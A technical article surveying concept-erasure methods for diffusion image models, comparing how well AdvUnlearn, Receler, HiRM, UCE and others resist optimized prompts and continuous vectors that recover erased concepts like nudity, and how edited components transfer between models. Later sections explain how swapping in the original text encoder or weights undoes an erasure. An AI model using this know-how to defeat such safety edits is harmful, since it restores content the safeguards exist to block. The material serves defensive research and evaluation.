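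On a hosted service, an attacker can change only the words of a prompt and sees only the finished images. Such an attacker often relies on fixed prompts prepared without access to the edited model. Anyone who has the weights can search for new prompts against the edited model itself, and can also replace words with continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. Five freely chosen tokens allow about $3\times10^{23}$ combinations, and continuous vectors allow far more.

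Each component leaves a different route open:

- **Text encoder.** The U-Net can still draw the concept, so the erasure fails if any input makes the edited encoder output a vector that used to produce it.
- **Cross-attention keys and values.** The erasure fails if some other text vector gets nearly the same keys and values as the concept's name did before the edit.
- **The rest of the U-Net.** The erasure fails if a prompt leads to image features that training didn't cover.

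Gong and colleagues tested all three kinds of U-Net edit on nudity. An attack that searched for new words against each edited model succeeded 80 percent of the time against UCE, 66 percent against ESD-u and 65 percent against concept ablation of all the U-Net's weights, so changing more of the U-Net helped only a little. The order changed with fixed prompts, which succeeded 33 percent of the time against UCE, 70 percent against ESD-u and 25 percent against concept ablation. Fixed prompts still worked 73 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, compared with 83 percent on version 1.4.

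### How AdvUnlearn trains against attacks

AdvUnlearn, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses adversarial training, a technique from image classification in which a model trains on inputs that currently fool it. It solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem looks for the prompt $c_{\text{adv}}$ that best brings the concept back in the current model:

$$c_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{\text{tar}})\big\|_2^2 .$$

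The search covers only prompts close to the original one. A good recovery prompt makes the edited model $\theta$ predict what the original model $\theta^*$ predicted for the concept's name. The outer problem then changes the weights so that this prompt stops working:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{keep}})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{\text{keep}})\big\|_2^2 .$$

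The first term is the ESD loss, with the recovery prompt in place of the concept's name. The second is the usual penalty for changing the predictions for retained prompts $c_{\text{keep}}$. Training runs for 1,000 rounds, each of which improves a recovery prompt in 30 small steps and then updates the weights once.

The retained prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of [object]", and each round uses five of them at random. For nudity, the object names come from COCO, and a language model removes any prompt likely to produce nudity. Without this filter, the attack success rate (ASR) was 38 percent instead of 21, presumably because some retained prompts preserved the content that training was meant to remove. With object names from ImageNet, the rate was 45 percent even after filtering.

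The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between resistance and damage. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but increased the attack success rate from 13 to 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity.

Each round of adversarial training took 79 seconds on a workstation graphics card, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours. A faster version that improves the recovery prompt in one step instead of 30 would take about 3.4 hours, but its attack success rate was 29 percent.

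### AdvUnlearn on the U-Net and on the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training either the U-Net or the text encoder. They then attacked each model with text prompts optimized against it.

| Weights trained | Training | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| U-Net | ESD | 73% | 18.2 |
| U-Net | ESD on recovery prompts | 43% | 26.5 |
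| U-Net | AdvUnlearn | 65% | 19.9 |
| Text encoder | ESD | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | 21% | 19.3 |

In the U-Net, training on recovery prompts cut the ASR by 30 points but clearly damaged ordinary images. Adding the retained prompts repaired most of the damage but raised the ASR back to 65 percent. In the text encoder, the complete method reached an ASR of 21 percent with a similar FID.

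The model with the lowest ASR in the table looks resistant because it has lost much of its ability to generate images. Zhang and colleagues found two more extreme cases among existing methods. EraseDiff, which fine-tunes the U-Net, had an ASR of 2 percent and an FID of 233, and its images looked much the same whatever the prompt. ScissorHands had an ASR of 7 percent and an FID of 129.

FID also understates the damage from AdvUnlearn's encoder edit, which lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290, while ESD on the U-Net lowered it to 0.302. But the edited encoder can resist attacks better than plain ESD without this extra damage. With $\gamma=0.7$, its CLIP score was 0.300, close to that of ESD on the U-Net, and its ASR was about half as high (37 percent compared with 73 percent).

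### Other concepts and continuous vectors

The next table shows the ASR for AdvUnlearn's text-encoder edit under word prompts and under continuous vectors. It also includes two methods that change selected U-Net weights, tested with word prompts only.

| Erased concept | SalUn, words | ScissorHands, words | AdvUnlearn, words | AdvUnlearn, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 11% | 7% | 21% | 39% |
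| Van Gogh's style | – | – | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 62% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 42% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| Parachute | 74% | 24% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 14% | 8% | 4% | 24% |

For styles and objects, AdvUnlearn blocked nearly all the word prompts and did little damage to image quality, with an FID of about 17 to 18. For nudity, SalUn resisted word prompts better than AdvUnlearn did, but its FID was 33.6.

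Continuous vectors brought every concept back much more often, including nudity in 39 percent of cases. AdvUnlearn also trains against continuous vectors, so the gap isn't simply due to training on words. The test attack learns its vector from several images of the concept, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such a vector can represent even objects the model never saw in training. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the model kept the concept. In this case the model did keep it, because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged.

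The results for word prompts matter most for a hosted service that accepts only text, while the last column is more relevant to anyone who releases the weights.

### Defenses placed in the denoiser

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) applied adversarial training to the denoiser a year before AdvUnlearn. It adds a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer and freezes everything else. The erasers have about 3 million weights, which amounts to 0.37 percent of the U-Net's weights. Training alternates between updating the erasers with the ESD loss and optimizing continuous vectors to bring the concept back.

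Receler also limits where in the picture an eraser can act. The original model's attention maps show where the concept is, and a mask $M$ is 1 at those locations and 0 elsewhere. With $o^l$ for the output of the eraser in layer $l$, and $L$ for the number of layers, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|o^l\odot(1-M)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

which penalizes any change outside the concept's area.

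Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each part by erasing ten everyday objects, one at a time. They used paraphrased rather than optimized prompts, such as "stealth bomber" for an airplane.

| Parts used | Erased object appears | Other objects appear |
|---|---|---|
| ESD loss on all weights | 39% | 75% |
| Erasers only | 35% | 77% |
| Erasers and mask | 26% | 80% |
| Erasers and adversarial training | 21% | 76% |
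| All three | 18% | 82% |

Adversarial training gave the larger gain in removal, but the mask improved both removal and preservation.

Attacks recovered nudity from Receler 31 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for ESD and 52 percent for UCE. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of attack and measured success rates of 20 percent for AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder, and 71 percent for ESD. Relative to ESD in each test, the success rate was 43 percent lower for Receler and 72 percent lower for AdvUnlearn, so Receler probably resists nudity attacks less well than AdvUnlearn. Fixed prompts recovered nudity from Receler only 1 percent of the time, but they recovered violence 59 percent of the time.

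Concept Pinpoint Eraser, the gated edit of cross-attention, comes closer to AdvUnlearn. Its developers, Lee and colleagues, report that the attack succeeded on 30 percent of 142 nudity prompts, compared with 21 percent for AdvUnlearn. The difference is 13 prompts and could partly be chance. For Van Gogh's style, the attack never succeeded against Concept Pinpoint Eraser and succeeded 2 percent of the time against AdvUnlearn.

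Concept Pinpoint Eraser also did much less damage to other images. On a 100-point scale, its CLIP score on COCO captions was 0.15 points below the unedited model's, while AdvUnlearn's was 2.1 points below in its own test. By these figures, a cross-attention edit can offer nearly the same resistance with less damage. But like Receler, it suits a hosted service better than a public release, because its protection is in a removable module.

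RECE, which repeatedly searches for text vectors that a closed-form edit missed, is less resistant than AdvUnlearn. In Gong and colleagues' test, it cut the attack success rate from UCE's 33 percent to 13 percent for fixed prompts, but only from 80 to 65 percent when the attack searched for new words. Still, it resisted new prompts as well as concept ablation of all the weights did, with a far smaller edit.

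ScissorHands is based on pruning, which removes the connections a network needs least. It finds the U-Net connections most sensitive to the concept, resets them and fine-tunes the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it resisted word prompts about as well as AdvUnlearn for most objects, but its FID was between 55 and 68. The connections it resets probably also serve many other concepts.

### HiRM and the other methods under one set of attacks

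Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM, attacked 13 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. HiRM doesn't use adversarial training. The table covers the methods that change weights, tested with two collections of fixed prompts and one attack optimized against each edited model.

| Method | Component | Fixed prompts A | Fixed prompts B | Optimized prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
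| Unedited | – | 96% | 68% | 78% | 0.315 |
| ESD | U-Net | 79% | 57% | 75% | 0.313 |
| Concept ablation | U-Net | 53% | 7% | 43% | 0.316 |
| EraseDiff | U-Net | 2% | 4% | 18% | 0.307 |
| SalUn | Selected U-Net weights | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0.293 |
| ScissorHands | Selected U-Net weights | 12% | 2% | 23% | 0.309 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 3% | 2% | 41% | 0.293 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 6% | 12% | 35% | 0.306 |
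| RECE | Cross-attention | 1% | 0.4% | 22% | 0.277 |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 6% | 21% | 54% | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | Text encoder | 0% | 8% | 23% | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | Text encoder | 1% | 3% | 19% | 0.306 |

Many methods looked almost perfect when tested on fixed prompts. For example, the attack success rate against MACE was 3 percent or less on both collections of fixed prompts, but 41 percent when the attack could use the edited model to search for prompts.

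In this table, the component a method edits doesn't predict its resistance. HiRM-S and Diff-QuickFix both edit only the encoder's first block, but optimized prompts succeeded 19 percent of the time against HiRM-S and 54 percent against Diff-QuickFix. EraseDiff edits the U-Net and had almost the same attack success rate and CLIP score as HiRM-S, but it interfered more with other content on UnlearnCanvas, where erasing an object left only 48 percent of styles recognizable.

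These figures are hard to compare with those from other papers. RECE's rate under optimized prompts is 22 percent here and 65 percent in its own paper. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same nine nudity terms as targets, which may have made RECE both stronger and more damaging. Its FID was 29.7 in their test and 2.8 in the RECE paper. EraseDiff differs even more, since the version that Zhang and colleagues tested could barely respond to prompts. An engineer therefore has to attack the edited file itself rather than rely on a published rate for the method.

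Lee and colleagues also report tests in which the attacker controls part of the image. In one, the erased model finishes a picture that the unedited model started. Averaged over 13 objects and styles, a classifier recognized the erased concept in 9 percent of images for HiRM-S, 38 percent for ESD-x and 43 percent for UCE. HiRM-S leaves the U-Net unchanged, but it probably resists this attack because it replaces the concept's text vectors with those of a substitute, so the remaining steps steer the picture toward the substitute.

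### Combining encoder and denoiser edits

Editing the text encoder and editing the denoiser leave different ways to recover the concept, so doing both may block more of them. Lee and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev by adding HiRM-R's edited CLIP encoder to models whose denoisers other methods had already edited. They didn't train the combinations further.

| Denoiser edit | Fixed prompts A, alone | With HiRM-R | Fixed prompts B, alone | With HiRM-R |
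|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 38% | 25.4% | 9.7% |
| ESD | 41% | 13% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Concept ablation | 12% | 3% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| EraseAnything | 29% | 3% | 6.6% | 2.5% |

On collection A, the model edited with HiRM-R alone produced 43 percent as many nude images as the unedited model. If the edits failed independently, combining HiRM-R with ESD would give an ASR of about 18 percent, and combining it with EraseAnything would give about 13 percent. The measured rates were lower, at 13 and 3 percent, so the edits seem to complement each other. This fits the design of FLUX, where HiRM-R acts through modulation and EraseAnything through attention.

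The combinations barely reduced image quality, with CLIP scores at most 0.001 lower than for the denoiser edit alone. But combining edits didn't always help. Concept ablation did slightly worse on collection B with HiRM-R than without it. All these prompts were also fixed in advance. An attack that uses the combined model to search for prompts might find some that get past both edits, but Lee and colleagues didn't run one on FLUX.

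One experiment combined edits for different concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. HiRM-S removed nudity through the encoder, and SPEED removed 50 celebrities through cross-attention. Both erasures still worked. The attack success rate was about 1 percent on collection A, and 4 percent of the erased celebrities were recognized. However, recognition of other celebrities fell from 88 to 79 percent, so an engineer has to test the retained concepts again after combining edits.

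### Component or adversarial training?

In AdvUnlearn, moving the same method from the U-Net to the text encoder lowered the attack success rate from 65 to 21 percent. This suggests that the choice of component matters most, but the comparison covers only one loss and one concept. The encoder may be easier to defend because words reach the U-Net only through it, and because its output stays the same at every denoising step, while an edit to the U-Net has to work on a different noisy image each time.

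Concept Pinpoint Eraser gives the clearest evidence for adversarial training, because Lee and colleagues switched it on and off within the same component:

| Edit to cross-attention | ASR without adversarial training | ASR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix | 80% | 53% |
| Gated module | 82% | 30% |

The gate alone gave no protection, but it made adversarial training almost twice as effective. A denoiser edit can become much more resistant to recovery prompts if the trained module can respond to them without changing everything else, so AdvUnlearn's small gain in the U-Net doesn't show that denoisers are hard to defend.

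Adversarial training seems less important in the text encoder. HiRM-S reached 19 percent without it, though possibly under a weaker attack. DES allows a more direct comparison, because Ahn and Jung tested it alongside AdvUnlearn, and it resisted the strongest attack about as well. DES and HiRM both set a target for the encoder's output, which may protect against many prompts without searching for each one. Choosing the encoder isn't enough, since Diff-QuickFix also edits it and reached 54 percent.

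The published evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that the text encoder resists attacks better than the denoiser. AdvUnlearn's comparison also omits a run of ESD on the encoder with the 243 retained prompts but no recovery prompts, which would separate the two explanations. If that run also reached about 21 percent at the same CLIP score, most of the 22 hours of adversarial training would be unnecessary.

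## Reusing an erased component in other models, and how a swap undoes it

Someone who hosts fifty fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion would have to repeat an erasure fifty times, unless an edited part from one model also works in the others. With AdvUnlearn, which takes about 22 hours to train, reuse would save weeks of training. But if the edited part is easy to swap in, someone can just as easily restore the original and undo the erasure.

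### When a part fits another model

An edited text encoder works in a model whose denoiser was trained with the unedited version of that encoder. Matching dimensions aren't enough, because two encoders can both produce 77 vectors of 768 numbers but represent "cat" with completely different values. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, so they can share an edited encoder. Fuchi and Takagi note that developers of community models often leave the encoder unchanged, and that few different encoders are in use. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different CLIP encoder with 1,024 numbers per vector, so an encoder from version 1.4 won't work in it. SDXL has two text encoders, and an edited encoder could replace only one of them. The other would still supply the concept, as T5 does in FLUX.1-dev.

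A change to the denoiser can be applied to another model only if every edited matrix has a counterpart of the same shape in that model. The two models should also descend from the same base model. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so the same change can have a similar effect in two fine-tunes of one base. Two models trained from scratch might have matrices of identical shapes, but their weights wouldn't correspond.

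### Replacing the text encoder

The Diffusers library stores a model's text encoder, tokenizer, U-Net and autoencoder in separate folders, so a swap takes only a few steps:

1. Check that both encoders have the same configuration, which for CLIP ViT-L/14 means 12 blocks, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 49,408.
2. Compare the receiving model's encoder with OpenAI's original. If the weights differ, its developer fine-tuned the encoder too, and the swap will discard that training.
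3. Generate a set of test images before changing anything.
4. Load the receiving model with the edited encoder as its `text_encoder`, and keep everything else.
5. Save the result, reload it and confirm that a prompt for the target gives the edited encoder's vectors.

Zhang and colleagues released AdvUnlearn on Hugging Face as an edited text encoder for Stable Diffusion, under a license that permits reuse.

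### How well edited encoders transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn's nudity-erasing encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it into three other models without further training. Two of these, DreamShaper and Protogen, are community models based on Stable Diffusion. The table gives each measure first with the model's own encoder, then with AdvUnlearn's.

| Model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
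|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% → 21% | 16.7 → 19.3 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96% → 16% | 16.9 → 19.3 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90% → 61% | 23.0 → 27.4 | 0.312 → 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83% → 43% | 20.6 → 24.5 | 0.314 → 0.298 |

In version 1.5, the encoder worked about as well as in the model it came from. The gap between 16 and 21 percent is about seven prompts out of 142, so it may be due to chance. In DreamShaper, the attack still succeeded about two-thirds as often as before the swap, and in Protogen about half as often. FID also rose more in these two models.

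Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result in version 1.5 to its similarity to version 1.4. The training loss suggests why similarity matters. AdvUnlearn adjusts the encoder until the U-Net of version 1.4 no longer predicts nudity from its vectors, but those vectors may still contain traces of nudity that this particular U-Net doesn't turn into a picture. Let $W'$ be a key or value projection in version 1.4, $W'+D$ the same projection after someone else's fine-tuning, and $\tilde c$ an edited text vector. The receiving model computes

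$$(W'+D)\,\tilde c = W'\tilde c + D\tilde c .$$

AdvUnlearn's training controlled the first term but not the second, which grows as the fine-tuned model differs more from the original. The rest of the U-Net has changed too, and a model fine-tuned on many pictures of people may need less prompting to draw a nude.

Some of the extra damage may come from the swap itself, which discards any fine-tuning the developers of DreamShaper or Protogen did on the text encoder. An engineer can check by putting OpenAI's *unedited* encoder into the model and measuring FID again. Any rise in FID in that test comes from the swap rather than the erasure.

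An encoder should transfer better if it gives the target concept the same vectors as a harmless prompt, because any U-Net that receives exactly the vectors for "painting" will draw a painting, however its developer fine-tuned it. HiRM-S trains the encoder to do this, though it matches the harmless vectors only approximately. Testing it with the same three models would show whether it transfers better.

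Two other groups moved edited encoders between Stable Diffusion models, but they show the results only as example images. Fuchi and Takagi used few-shot unlearning to erase Snoopy from the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then moved the encoder to version 1.4. Snoopy no longer appeared, and the model could still draw the Eiffel Tower. They also erased the Eiffel Tower from an encoder and put it into DreamShaper, where the tower no longer appeared. They conclude that erasing a concept from an encoder guarantees its removal from every model that uses that encoder. AdvUnlearn's 61 percent in DreamShaper shows that this claim is too strong, at least when someone optimizes the prompts. Few-shot unlearning also trains its encoder through one U-Net, so it has the same weakness in principle.

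Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM, tested HiRM-R's encoder on a U-Net with a LoRA that makes images more attractive. The model stopped generating dogs but kept the park and trees behind them, and it still generated cats and lakes properly. A second test with frogs went equally well. Diff-QuickFix's encoder also worked with the LoRA, although it transferred poorly to FLUX.1-dev.

### Moving a cross-attention edit

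An engineer can also extract an edit to cross-attention and add it to another fine-tune of the same base model:

1. Find the exact model that the edit started from. Subtracting version 1.4 from an edited version 1.5 would mix the edit with the differences between the versions.
2. For each of the 32 key and value matrices, compute $\Delta W = W_{\text{edited}}-W'$. An edit made with ESD-x also needs the query and output projections.
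3. Add each $\Delta W$ to the matching matrix in the receiving model.
4. Save the model and confirm that no other matrix changed.

Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers is safer. At 16 bits, a weight near 0.05 can change only in steps of about 0.00003, so rounding can distort a small edit.

For a closed-form edit, it is possible to calculate how far the result will miss. UCE replaces $W'$ with $W'M$, where $M$ sends the target's vector $c$ approximately to the anchor's vector $c^*$. The difference to move is therefore $\Delta W = W'(M-I)$. In a fine-tune whose projection is $W'+D$, the target should now produce $(W'+D)c^*$. It actually produces

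$$(W'+D)c+W'(c^*-c) = (W'+D)c^* + D(c-c^*).$$

The last term is the error. If fine-tuning changed the projection's response to $c-c^*$ by 10 percent, the edit is off by 10 percent of the intended shift. Concepts that the original edit preserved exactly are still unaffected by it, because $\Delta W c_j$ is still zero.

UCE can avoid this error. Multiplying the receiving model's own matrices by $M$ gives $(W'+D)M$, which sends the target to the anchor's output in that model. This works if the two models share a text encoder. If they don't, recomputing the edit takes seconds. $M$ takes 2.4 MB, compared with 77 MB for the 32 differences. Moving a weight difference is more useful for gradient-trained edits, such as ESD-x, which have no such matrix.

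### Evidence for moving denoiser edits

The evidence here is thin, and much of it is again example images. The main attempt is by Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. Their method, SPM, freezes the U-Net and adds a very small module to its layers. For a layer with input $x$ and weights $\widetilde W$ in the receiving model, the output becomes

$$y=\widetilde W x+\gamma\,(v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}x)\,v_{\text{sig}} .$$

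The vector $v_{\text{reg}}$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the input, and $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the correction. The value of $\gamma$ depends on how closely the prompt matches the concept, measured by CLIP similarity or shared tokens, whichever is higher. With $\gamma$ fixed at 1, the module is a weight difference that can be merged into $\widetilde W$.

Lyu and colleagues trained these modules on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added them to version 1.5 and three popular community models: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper 8. In their examples, the targets disappeared and other content stayed the same. SPM takes 1.2 hours of training per concept, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD, but ESD has to be repeated for every model. By these figures, SPM takes less total training time when a concept is erased from two or more models.

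However, an edit that can be moved to other models can still be weak. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on version 1.4 itself, optimized prompts brought back Van Gogh's style in 88 percent of cases after SPM and 36 percent after ESD. They brought back churches in 94 percent of cases after SPM and 60 percent after ESD. Moving SPM to another model is unlikely to make it more resistant to such prompts.

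In HiRM's LoRA experiment, Lee and colleagues added a LoRA to U-Nets edited with UCE and MACE. The order of addition doesn't matter, so this gives the same weights as adding each edit to a U-Net that already has the LoRA, and the experiment is also evidence about transferring edits. Both methods still suppressed dogs, but UCE changed the pose of a cat and MACE removed the cat. These methods can damage similar concepts without a LoRA too, so the transfer may not be the cause.

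Li and colleagues show SPEED removing Snoopy and Van Gogh's style together from DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. But SPEED can compute a new edit for each model in seconds, so these results don't establish that an edit computed for one model can be reused in another.

An erasure edit can fit another model and still work poorly there, most clearly in distilled few-step models. Such a model often has the same architecture as its teacher (the slower model it was trained to imitate) and starts from its weights, so every matrix matches in shape. Yet *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that erasure transferred from the teacher is significantly less effective than in the teacher. The changes made by erasure and by speeding up the model are mostly at right angles, so they don't simply cancel out. But small changes to a few-step model's weights can drastically alter its next prediction, so an edit tuned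 for the teacher may not have the intended effect.

### Checks after a transfer

Test results from the original model don't carry over, so the erased component needs to be tested again in the receiving model. Those results should be compared with the receiving model's results before the transfer, because community models differ in how often they produce nudity and in how they draw everything else.

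- Rerun the minimum test sheet, and add images from an empty prompt.
- Optimize new recovery prompts against the combined model. Prompts found for the original model may miss weaknesses that the new denoiser adds.
- Test what the fine-tune is for. A model made for anime portraits should still draw them in its usual style.
- Repeat the tests with any LoRA that users commonly add.

If the concept still appears too often, further training on the receiving model can start from the edited encoder or weight difference.

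### How a swap undoes the erasure

The five steps for installing an edited encoder can also be used to replace it with the original. CompVis trained the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with OpenAI's public encoder, so putting that encoder back restores the unedited model exactly. The file is about 490 MB, and the swap takes one line of code and no training. HiRM, DES, AdvUnlearn and few-shot unlearning all have this weakness, however well they resist prompts.

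An edit inside the denoiser is harder to undo only if the unedited denoiser is private.

| Location of the edit | Original denoiser is public | Original denoiser is private |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder with a public original | Put the original encoder back | Put the original encoder back |
| Separate module in the denoiser | Delete the module | Delete the module |
| Merged into the denoiser's weights | Put the original denoiser back | No exact reversal by swapping files |

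The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoiser is public, so merging an edit into it offers little more protection than editing the text encoder. The choice matters more when a company trains its own denoiser with a public text encoder and releases only the erased version. Anyone could undo an encoder edit in that model by swapping in the public encoder, but nobody outside the company would have the original denoiser to swap in.

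A private fine-tune of a public model is an intermediate case. Suppose a company fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4, erases a concept from the keys and values, and releases the result. A user could copy the 32 public key and value matrices from version 1.4 over the edited ones. This would lose the company's fine-tuning of those matrices, but it would probably bring the concept back if the two models are still similar. Reversing ESD-u this way would mean replacing nearly the whole U-Net, which would discard most of the fine-tuning.

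### Hosted services and open releases

Two 2023 papers disagreed on whether users with access to the weights can undo an erasure. Gandikota and colleagues wrote of ESD that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and described the edited weights as safe to distribute. Kumari and colleagues wrote that concept ablation doesn't stop a user with full access to the weights from reintroducing the concept, and cited methods that teach a model a new subject from a few images.

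Gandikota and colleagues were comparing ESD with filters and guidance methods, which a user can switch off in the code. Edited weights can't be switched off this way, and elsewhere in the paper they claim only that erasure is difficult to circumvent. That claim is defensible, but the stronger claim that erasure can't be circumvented is wrong for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because a user can download the original model. Even when the original is private, fine-tuning can teach the model the concept again. Kim and Qi describe IMMA, a method that changes weights in advance to make unauthorized fine-tuning less effective, but it can't stop anyone from using a public original.

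Users of a hosted service cannot access the model files, so they cannot replace an edited encoder with the original. A removable encoder is then an advantage, because the operator can use one edited encoder in many models and update it when someone finds a new prompt that recovers the erased concept. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls.

That protection depends on what the service lets users upload. A full model usually comes with its own text encoder, and some LoRA files change the encoder as well as the U-Net. The operator should load only the denoiser weights from such files, keep the edited encoder, and test the combination before release. Uploaded token embeddings also call for caution because they are continuous vectors, which AdvUnlearn resists less well than words.

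In an open release, erasure can prevent accidental nudity or casual imitation of an artist when people use the model as supplied, but it can't keep the concept from someone willing to replace a file or fine-tune the model.
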